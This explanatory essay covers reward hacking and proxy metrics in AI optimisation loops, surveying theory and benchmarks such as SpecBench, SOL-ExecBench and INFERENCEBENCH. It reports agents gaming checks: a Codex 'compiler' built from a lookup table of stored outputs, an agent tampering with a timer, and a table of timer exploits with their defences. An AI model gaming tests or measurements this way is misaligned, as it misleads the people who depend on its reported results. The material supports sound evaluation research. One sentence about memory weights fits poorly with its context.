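Repeated measurement does not help if the metric leaves out something that matters. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can be trusted never to rank a worse option above a better one. Their theory concerns policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ with

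J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and harms the goal. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. One proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy is unhackable, because a higher score never means a worse result for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

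If the robot can also act at random, one possible policy has a 50% chance of cleaning the attic. That policy scores half a point on the first proxy, while always cleaning the kitchen scores zero, even though the kitchen policy produces twice as much cleaning on average. The proxy has become hackable only because the robot has more policies to choose from.

The main theorem generalises this. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it must be equivalent, meaning that they rank its policies in the same order. A reward function is non-trivial if it does not give every policy the same value. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy that a small enough change to its action probabilities would produce. This is true of the set of all policies, and of the set of all policies that come close to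 the best possible proxy score. On such sets, a non-trivial proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the goal does.

This happens because expected reward is a weighted sum, and when two weighted sums have different relative weights, some small trade raises one and lowers the other. Similarly, different versions of the booking site scored higher with memory weights of 0.2 and 0.5.

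For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement to exclude a degenerate case where the policies differ along only one dimension. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but not that a company's own metric is one.

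The impossibility theorem does not show that an optimisation loop's score must be hackable on the candidates it tests, because the loop tests only a finite number of them, perhaps a few thousand programs. The theorem also does not show that a search will find the flaw in a hackable proxy. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true objective rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, including pairs that don't matter in practice. For example, a policy that neglects the dishes but solves climate change makes a dishwashing score hackable, but a robot learning to wash dishes will not find that policy. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. That rate is high, but there was no reward hacking in the other four.

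People deciding whether to release a new version need a much weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy. For the booking company, this would mean that the new site is no worse than the old one, even if the score is wrong for thousands of other possible sites.

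Simulators have a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, a simulator either ranks all policies as reality does, gives them all the same value, or reverses the order of at least one pair. Here, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee an exception. Simulating only a short way ahead limits the harm because errors have less time to build up. The paper derives a horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

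### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Economists have studied incomplete metrics as a problem of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor puts effort t₁ into the details and t₂ into finishing on time, and the owner's benefit is B(t₁, t₂). A job done with no attention to detail is worthless however punctual it is, so B(0, t₂) = 0. The owner pays the contractor a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured punctuality.

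If α is positive, the contractor earns money for time spent on punctuality but not for time spent on details, though both are equally tiring. The contractor therefore puts all their effort into punctuality, and the job is worthless. If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide a normal day's work as the owner asks. The best contract of this form is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly. Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores make the same argument, since tests measure basic skills better than they measure curiosity.

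The result depends on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus and on the two tasks competing for effort. When work on one also helps the other, as when simplifying code makes it both faster and easier to maintain, rewarding the measured task can improve both.

An optimisation loop is like a contractor who works only for the bonus. It judges edits only by the score and the gates, so it keeps an edit that makes a program 1% faster and nearly unreadable. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to give the agent instructions and have a person judge its work, but then the loop could no longer run unattended. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, suits loops better. The booking company could let the agent change only the database queries, which can be scored by speed and checked for correct results, and leave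 page design to people.

### How far can an agent push a proxy?

Gao and colleagues measured what happens to a goal as a proxy for it is optimised harder. They studied reward models, which predict how much people would like a language model's answer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and called its output the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

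They tried two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The fitted formulas for the gold score were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

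reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimising the proxy, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The distance grows slowly with the number of answers, n: d is about 1.9 for n = 100, 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models, and proxies with more training data, allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined.

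Random noise like that in the selection example can't explain the fall, because with such noise a higher measured gain always means a higher expected true gain. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failures. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. The exact curves apply to language models of 2022, which were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The gold score was also only a stand-in for human judgement.

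Later theory explains why some proxies fail and others do not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the correlation between metric and goal disappears among the top candidates but the goal still improves as the score rises.

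Write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error. If both are normally distributed around zero, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this expression contains the same fraction as the selection example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the expression positive, so the law is benign. Without that assumption, the expression can be negative. With a = 0.25, b = 1 and c = −0.4, the goal falls by a third of a point for each extra point on the metric. A negative c means that error tends to inflate the scores of worse candidates more, as when deleting a feature from the booking site makes the pages faster.

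Normal distributions also make huge errors extremely rare, but a faulty evaluator may produce them much more often. Suppose real gains never exceed 5%, but one edit in a thousand triggers a bug in the timer and appears to gain 90%. The chance that the top-scoring edit is one of these is about 10% after 100 edits, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000, so more searching makes the result worse. If the affected edits are otherwise ordinary, this is the weak form of the law. If they tend to break the program, it is closer to the strong form.

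Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large scoring errors are most likely for candidates that serve the goal poorly, so the worst candidates get the best scores. In their example, performance on the goal falls faster when extreme errors are less common. The effect of large errors therefore depends on which candidates get them as well as how often they occur.

Whether a proxy fails also depends on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy leads to catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. With a sufficiently limited agent, some proxy containing far less information can still improve on the present situation. A proxy that worked with one agent may therefore need checking again when a more capable agent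 replaces it.

### When is a proxy safe enough?

For most companies, a proxy is safe enough if the version they release serves the goal better than the version it replaces and they would notice if it did not, which is a much weaker requirement than unhackability.

Real differences between candidates should be large compared with the errors in measuring them. A company can check this by comparing the spread of its candidates' scores with the spread of scores from repeated runs of the unchanged program. If the two are about the same, the loop is mostly picking candidates that scored well by chance, and better measurement will help more than a better agent.

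Large errors should be impossible, or at least easy to spot. Gates and an evaluator that the agent can't edit both help. If an edit appears to make a page 90% faster, the loop should stop until someone has looked at it. Limits on what a candidate can do also help. A bad version of Google's data-centre formula would have wasted capacity, but it couldn't have sent a job to a machine without room for it.

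The search should also stay within the range where people have compared the proxy with the goal, or people should make new comparisons as the search moves outside it. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting fresh judgements and retraining the proxy k times during reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by βd log k, if α and β stay the same. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had roughly the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A held-out evaluation can show when to stop, because its score levels off or falls while the visible score still rises. People should use it sparingly, because a held-out score used to make hundreds of choices becomes a target as well.

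If the agent could improve its score by sacrificing something important that the score omits, that thing needs a gate or must be beyond the agent's control. The metric must also affect the goal, or the causes that the agent can change must affect both. Past correlations can't establish this, so the company would have to test a metric like pages opened by running an experiment and counting bookings.

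Finally, the optimisation loop must be allowed to end without accepting any change. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes an optimiser that adjusts the rules controlling an AI agent. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task whose score is fairly easy to game, the optimiser found no general rule worth accepting and left the agent unchanged.

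## What happens when agents are scored on how fast code runs?

Speed has most of the properties a good score needs. A computer can time a program in seconds, almost everyone prefers a faster program, and the old version provides a gate, because the new one should produce the same output. The company with the booking website could therefore let an agent work on its search code with little preparation.

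A program's running time depends on the inputs, the machine and the precision of the arithmetic, and evaluators often time only one part of a larger program. An agent can therefore score very well under the conditions the evaluator uses without making anything faster for users.

### What a measured time leaves open

Code can be fast on some inputs and slow on others. If the booking company's test replays only popular searches, an agent could store the results of those searches in memory. The test would then run much faster, but someone looking for a hostel in a small town would wait as long as before.

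Much of the research on this problem concerns kernels, small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor or similar chip. In *CANN BENCH*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier test for Huawei's AI chips because many of its tasks used only one input size, so a kernel suited only to that size could pass. Their test has 20 public and 80 hidden cases for each operation, with varied input sizes and number formats.

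How fast code runs also depends on the hardware. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) compares two NVIDIA processors of the same generation, the RTX 5090 for desktop computers and the B200 for servers. Only the B200 has a unit for moving blocks of data, so code that relies on this unit for speed loses its advantage on the RTX 5090. Even the position of code and data in memory can change a timing, a familiar problem in compiler research.

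The evaluator also has to define "the same output". Computers store most numbers approximately, and calculating with 16 bits per number instead of 32 is often faster but less accurate. A small loss of accuracy might be harmless in a ranking of hotels but unacceptable in a bill. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that write kernels for NVIDIA chips, allows lower precision only if the input and output formats stay the same and the results stay within tight limits.

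The choice that causes the most trouble is whether to time the whole program or one part. Suppose a part takes a share p of the total running time and an agent makes it s times as fast. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of the whole program:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If sorting the results takes 5% of the time needed to produce a page on the booking site, doubling the sorting speed makes the whole page only about 2.6% faster, since 1 / (0.95 + 0.025) = 1.026. Even if sorting took no time, the gain would be only 5.3%.

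Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which shortened total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of that time. A company that had seen only the 23% figure would have expected a much larger saving, but 1% is still useful because training such a model is so expensive.

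### When a faster part does not help the whole

In an appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's gains disappear outside the test it was optimising for. They work at Weco AI, which sells agents that optimise code and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the results are unlikely to help it sell them.

Researchers gave agents 43 kernel tasks, each with a working version in PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. The visible score was how fast the kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured how quickly the model trained, a result the agent could not see during its search.

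They also used 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of difficult puzzles in areas such as scheduling and packing. They scored each program on the quality of its solutions rather than its speed. The agent saw results on a limited set of puzzle instances, and the researchers then ran its program on the full hidden set.

Three language models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) worked on every task for 100 steps, three times in each of five versions of the loop. One version was the plain loop, and in the other four the agents reviewed their own search. Across all five versions, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. In the plain loop alone, the figures were 78.5% and 44.1%.

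Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" broadly to cover all of these cases. They count a kernel as a hack if it is faster on its own but the complete model either trains no faster or fails to run. Some of these kernels were exploits. For example, an agent can make a kernel faster on its own by switching off the calculation of gradients, but the kernel is then useless for training because a model needs gradients to learn.

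Other kernels may have been real improvements that were too small to notice in the complete model. If a kernel takes 5% of the training time and becomes 10% faster, the whole model trains about 0.46% faster. Suppose training speed varies by 2% from run to run and the researchers compare one run of each version. About 44% of the time, they would see no gain or a loss, and would label a real improvement as a hack. The 73.8% is therefore not a rate of cheating, but it is still discouraging for anyone who wanted faster training, because only a minority of the runs could have delivered it.

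Longer searches made the problem worse. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that improved in training grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the real gains early and then increasingly exploit the proxy. Part of the growth could also arise because a task can add to the gap only after the agent has improved the visible score, and more tasks reach that stage in 100 steps than in 10. But the extra steps clearly improved the visible score much more than training speed.

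### Asking agents to review their own search

In the other four versions of the loop, the agent sometimes paused to review its changes and scores and judge whether it was exploiting the test. If it thought so, the loop added a warning to the agent's later instructions. The table shows how often the visible score improved but the hidden score did not.

| When the agent reviewed its search | Kernel tasks | ALE-Bench tasks |
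|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, chosen at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, chosen at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score is the most natural policy, since the loop might be about to keep an exploit. It reduced the problem by 19 points on the kernel tasks but increased it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. The random reviews are even harder to interpret, because there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% do not. The good result at 15% may be partly luck. The ALE-Bench figures come from only 10 problems, so one unusual problem can change them a lot.

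A more basic weakness of self-review is that it leaves the score unchanged. The agent receives a warning, but the loop still selects whichever candidate does best on the visible test. If the booking company wants its pages to load faster, timing whole pages is a more direct remedy than asking the agent whether its faster sorting will help.

### Scoring a complete system

*INFERENCEBENCH* (July 2026) does score a complete system. An agent gets a language model, one powerful GPU and two hours to build a server that answers requests as fast as possible. It may use any software, change any setting or write its own code. The score is the speed-up over a simple PyTorch server in four scenarios. One measures the delay before the first token (a word or piece of a word), another the time for each further token, and a third the number of requests handled per second under heavy load. The fourth combines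 all three measures.

Every server must also pass two gates. The quality gate requires at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. For the integrity gate, a separate AI agent inspects the run's records for forbidden shortcuts, such as returning prewritten text or substituting a smaller model. When people checked 50 of the agent's decisions, they found one missed violation and no false alarms.

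The researchers tested 15 combinations of language model and agent software, for a total of 180 runs.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed both gates | 117 |
| Failed or did not complete the quality gate | 34 |
| No working server at the end | 18 |
| Flagged by the integrity gate | 11 |

In one of the flagged runs, the server's recorded speed was 118 million tokens per second, or a few billionths of a second per token. To produce a token, the GPU normally has to read the whole model from its memory, which takes about a thousandth of a second even for a heavily compressed model. The agent had interfered with the measurement rather than made the model faster. The server still passed the quality gate, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6, because the gate tests whether the server can answer questions, not whether it did any real work during the timed requests.

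The agents cheated openly less often than they simply failed, and cheating does not explain why they lost to a much simpler method. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved an average speed-up of 8.08. SMAC, a standard program for tuning settings, reached 11.53 in the same two hours by adjusting the options of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Trying settings at random reached 10.20. The best agent beat vLLM's default settings, which scored 4.05, but under heavy load every agent did worse on average than those defaults.

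The agents' scores were low partly because a run that ended without a valid server counted as a speed-up of 1, whatever the agent had achieved earlier. Some agents found a fast configuration and then broke it with a late change, which a simple keep-or-revert loop would have prevented. Counting the best valid server from each run instead of the last would have raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 3.89 to 7.77.

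The agents also searched very little. Almost all of them mentioned the relevant techniques, but in a typical run, the agent tried only one set of non-default vLLM options and spent the rest of the time repairing or re-measuring the server. SMAC had some help because people had listed the options for it to search, but the agents could look up the same options in the documentation. The score was already clear and automatic, so something else must have caused the shortfall, which matters for the bottleneck claim.

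When Claude Opus 4.7 was instructed to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking, its speed-up rose from 2.25 to 8.61, and 11 of its 12 runs passed both gates, up from 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, however, both did slightly worse with eight hours than with two, partly because more of their runs failed or broke the rules. These are older models, and newer ones may well search more carefully.

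### How agents cheat a timer, and how evaluators respond

The risk became widely known in February 2025, when Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. Sakana reported that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual PyTorch versions. Other programmers soon tried to reproduce the results, and one found that a supposedly faster kernel was about three times slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

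Later tests of kernel-writing agents have much stronger defences, but agents still try to cheat. While building SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues ran an optimising agent on all 235 of the benchmark's problems and flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for reward hacking. The main kinds of exploit and the defences against them are as follows.

| Exploit | Defence |
|---|---|
| Part of the work happens where the timer does not record it | Wait for all work to finish before stopping the clock, and forbid features that can hide work |
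| The program saves an answer during the correctness check and returns it during the timed runs | Change the inputs, clear stored data and check correctness several times |
| The program alters the timing code | Run each candidate separately and confirm that the timing code is unchanged |
| The program calculates less accurately than the task requires | Set tighter limits on numerical error |
| The program calls an existing library instead of doing the calculation itself | Give no credit for speed unless the candidate's own kernel did the work |

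The last defence, from Gao, Pan and colleagues, shows that what counts as cheating depends on the goal. A test of how well agents write kernels has to rule out calls to existing libraries, but a company that only wants a faster program should be pleased if an agent finds and uses a good one.

Defences can also exclude legitimate improvements. Lin and colleagues forbid programs from running several streams of work at once because agents used this feature to hide work from the timer, but programmers also use it to make software faster. Lin and colleagues accept this loss because they think the large calculations in language models gain little from the feature.

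Fixed rules catch only the tricks someone anticipated, so Lin and colleagues also have a language model read each program before it runs. A person reviews any program that might become a new baseline for the test. Tehrani and colleagues use automatic code analysis and a language-model judge while training GPT-5 to write kernels. Catching exploits matters more in training than in a single search, because a model that earns rewards for an exploit learns to use it again.

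For some calculations, the evaluator can also work out the shortest time that is physically possible. A chip can perform only so many operations and move only so much data each second, so the minimum time is

T_min = the larger of (operations needed / operations per second) and (bytes moved / bytes per second).

NVIDIA's B200 can move 8 terabytes per second to and from its main memory, so a calculation that has to move 8 gigabytes takes at least a millisecond. If a program appears to finish in a fifth of that time, either the estimate of the minimum is wrong or the program has skipped some of the work. Lin and colleagues investigate such results instead of accepting them as records. The estimate can be wrong because it is based only on the size of the data, not its content. If most of the numbers are zero, for example, a program may have a legitimate way to do less work.

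The minimum time also makes a better yardstick than the usual speed-up, which depends on how slow the original program was. If T_b is the time of a good existing program and T is the time of the candidate, Lin and colleagues calculate

score = (T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)).

A candidate that only matches the existing program scores 0.5, and one that reaches the physical limit scores 1. If the limit is 1 millisecond and the existing program takes 3, a candidate that takes 2 milliseconds scores 2/3. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between the agent's speed-ups over PyTorch and how close its kernels came to the limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still take more than ten times as long as the physical limit allows.

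### Speed-ups in real software

Agents often report large gains on isolated kernels. On an expanded version of KernelBench, a common test, Tehrani and colleagues report that the agent from their company, Makora, produced kernels that ran 2.12 times as fast on average as those from PyTorch's own compiler. In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested generated kernels in the software that people use to train and run AI models. They gave five language models 31 tasks taken from changes that developers had already made to projects such as PyTorch and vLLM.

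On average, the models' kernels passed all their own tests in 43% of attempts. Only 18.7% of attempts also kept the AI model accurate and the complete system about as fast as before. With the kernels that passed their own tests, the complete system produced the first token about 6% faster and later tokens 4% slower.

This result is better than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues compared each kernel with the one that the project's developers had written and reviewed. A result near 1 means that the model roughly matched the experts. The tasks also included fixing bugs and adding features, and the models did not have days to search for faster versions. The fall from 43% to 18.7% is more useful because it shows how many kernels pass their own tests but cause problems in the complete system.

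In March 2026, Tobias Lütke set an agent to work on Liquid, Shopify's open-source template language. The agent ran about 120 experiments, according to Willison. Lütke then proposed a change containing 93 commits (saved edits). It made Liquid 53% faster on the project's benchmark, with 61% fewer memory allocations.

The edits were small and easy to understand. One replaced a slow way of searching through text and cut parsing time by about 12%. Another prepared the text for the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, so the program no longer had to create it each time. Edits had to pass Liquid's 974 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its behaviour. Willison found the gain impressive because hundreds of people had worked on the code over 20 years.

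The change's effect on Shopify's customers is less clear. Liquid 5.12.0 came out on March 18, a few days after Lütke proposed the change, but the release notes collected by ecosyste.ms do not list the change. RubyGems' *liquid 5.13.0* (2026) shows that another version followed on June 29, but it is uncertain whether that version included the change. The benchmark measured the open-source version of Liquid, which is written in the programming language Ruby. Shopify (2026) explains on its engineering blog that its own storefronts already ran templates on an engine written in Rust, a faster language. The 53% is therefore weak evidence of how much faster shoppers' pages became.

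Amdahl's law limited how much a better template engine could help there anyway. Nearly half of the processor time for each request went on Ruby work outside the engine, so even an infinitely fast engine could have made the whole system only a little more than twice as fast. Shopify's engineers had cut response times by more than 20% earlier in the year and were running out of ways to improve the Ruby code. The remaining delays were spread across so many places that no single fix would help much.

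Shopify decided to replace its whole storefront renderer, the program that produces the shops' pages, with one written in Rust. Many AI agents wrote it in about 90 days. The new renderer had to reproduce a large collection of saved examples of what the old one did, and the agents added more examples as they discovered behaviour that nobody had recorded. By Black Friday, Shopify had accepted nearly 20,000 sets of changes. The new renderer has since handled tens of billions of requests a day, with half the processor use and half the median response time of the old one. For several of the largest merchants, pages load up to three times as fast.

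These measurements come from real shoppers' requests, which makes them much stronger evidence than a benchmark result. However, they are Shopify's own figures, and they don't show what an agent can achieve by optimising for a speed score. People chose the new language, designed the checking system and decided to replace the whole renderer. A loop that tested small edits to Liquid could not have found that solution, because it lay outside the code the agent was allowed to change.

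A speed gain measured on live traffic may not last when the traffic changes. Bernstein (2026), in *ZJIT is now as fast as YJIT*, compared two Ruby compilers, both written by people, on Shopify's storefronts. Over 24 hours, servers with the newer compiler answered requests slightly faster, and the compiler used 101 mebibytes of memory instead of 125. Bernstein asked whether the next 24 hours would look the same, since weekend traffic might use code that nobody had optimised. The booking company would face the same question if its agent had tuned the site on a replay of last week's searches. The company could run the old and new versions side by side, assign visitors to them at random, and wait until the comparison included a weekend and a holiday rush.

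## Can a test suite tell an agent that its program is correct?

Even when an agent is optimising a program for speed or cost, it can usually keep a change only if the program remains correct. The loop usually checks this with a test suite, such as Liquid's 974 unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer.

A test suite can check only a sample of what a program might have to do. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The booking website has to handle text, dates, currencies and the visitor's earlier clicks, so its possible behaviours are practically unlimited.

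Suppose the company draws n searches at random from real traffic, and the new version of the site handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 1,000 successful searches the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of searches fail. On a site with a million searches a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that nobody fitted the program to those searches, which is unsafe if an agent could see them and had hundreds of attempts.

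An agent that selects for speed is more likely to keep the errors its tests miss. Suppose it proposes 1,000 edits, 200 of them break something, and the tests catch 99% of the broken ones. Two broken edits pass, and they have an advantage on speed because a program that skips a check or ignores a rare case has less work to do.

Each test also needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which programmers call an oracle. Crashes are easy to judge, since a program that crashes is almost always wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs, which break an implicit rule about how the software should behave and are rarely detected by automated tools. For example, the booking site might charge a guest for two nights instead of three without showing an error. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and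 the simplest worked best. An agent can therefore help look for logic bugs, but a test suite that only checks for crashes will miss them.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far a program can be from correct while still passing its tests. The main study asked agents to build 30 systems programs, such as databases, compilers and the core of an operating system. The reference versions range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

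For each task, the agent got a written specification, starter code and a visible test suite averaging 59 tests. A second suite, averaging 93 tests, stayed hidden. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. A hidden test might use one query to join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department and filter the groups. The specification already requires these combinations and warns that people will use the program this way. The reference version passes both suites.

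Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. But the gap means little without the pass rates, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

The study covered about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several models. It also compared three kinds of loop. One always continued from the latest version, another kept the best version so far, as autoresearch does, and a third, called AIDE, explored a tree of alternatives.

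Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code with all three loops. No loop was reliably safer than the others. Keeping the best version produced the largest gap with Codex, and tree search produced the largest with OpenCode.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores because they passed more of the hidden tests, although even the strongest had some gap. Their visible scores were about the same as weaker models', so a company that compared models only on its visible tests would have seen little reason to pay for a stronger one.

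Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. However, the trend had an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

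One likely reason is that the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. A program with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 features and 780 for 40. If the suite has one test per feature, doubling the features doubles the tests but roughly quadruples the pairs that could go wrong.

The obvious remedy is to show the agent tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap in one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but in the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, and in several others it barely changed. They suggest that extra tests help when the agent could have solved the problem but had no sign that it existed, and do little when the combinations are hard to get right. But adding visible tests can change the visible pass rate as well as the hidden one. If the new tests are harder, the visible pass rate may fall and the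 gap may shrink without any improvement in the program. The hidden pass rate is therefore a better measure of whether the extra tests were worth writing.

### A compiler made of stored answers

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In one run of the C compiler task, Codex, working inside the AIDE loop, wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

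Codex also found a way to avoid writing a compiler at all. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and stored their correct outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. When the new "compiler" received a program, it calculated a hash (a short code that identifies the program's text), looked up the hash in the table, and produced instructions that printed the stored output. This approach passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

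The search chose the useless table over the genuine, half-working compiler because the table scored 97 on the visible tests and the compiler scored 53. The loop had not malfunctioned, because its rule was to prefer the higher visible score. A programmer who opened the file would have spotted the table immediately, but an unattended loop is meant to run without anyone having to check the file.

### Carlini's C compiler

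In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* had described a much more successful attempt. He set 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler. After two weeks and just under $20,000 in computing charges, the compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture suite, a large collection of demanding C programs.

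Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks to block changes that broke working code.

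Compiling Linux required a different kind of test. It is one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini used GCC as an oracle. His test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

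This worked because a good C compiler already existed. Shopify's old renderer provided a similar reference when agents rewrote it in Rust. A company that wants a new program has nothing to compare it with, so it has to supply the right answers in some other way.

Zhao and colleagues later ran Carlini's compiler on their own tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, while the AIDE agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. Almost all the hidden failures involved invalid programs. Carlini's compiler accepted a program that gave three values to a function that takes two, and another that assigned text to a numerical variable, both of which a C compiler should reject. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so it gave the agents no reason to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

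The 83.3% pass rate probably overstates how well the compiler performs on unfamiliar tests. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the torture suite, which the agents had used during development. If the compiler passed all of those, as Zhao and colleagues report, it passed only about two-thirds of the other 149. Those 149 included 61 invalid programs, and the compiler must have accepted more than 40 of them.

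This matters very little to someone who wants to build Linux, which is valid C, but the compiler would be dangerous for someone writing new code, who relies on it to catch mistakes.

The two accounts of the project conflict. Carlini gives the compiler's size as 100,000 lines, while Zhao and colleagues give 186,000. The compiler may have grown, since Carlini said that Claude would keep changing it after he published, or the two counts may include different files. Zhao and colleagues write that Claude built it under continuous human supervision, but Carlini writes that the agents worked "without active human intervention" and chose their own next tasks. Carlini's account is the better evidence on this point because he was there, but it also shows that he repeatedly intervened in the tests. People supervised the evaluator more than the code, and the compiler's main weakness was in an area the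 evaluator did not cover.

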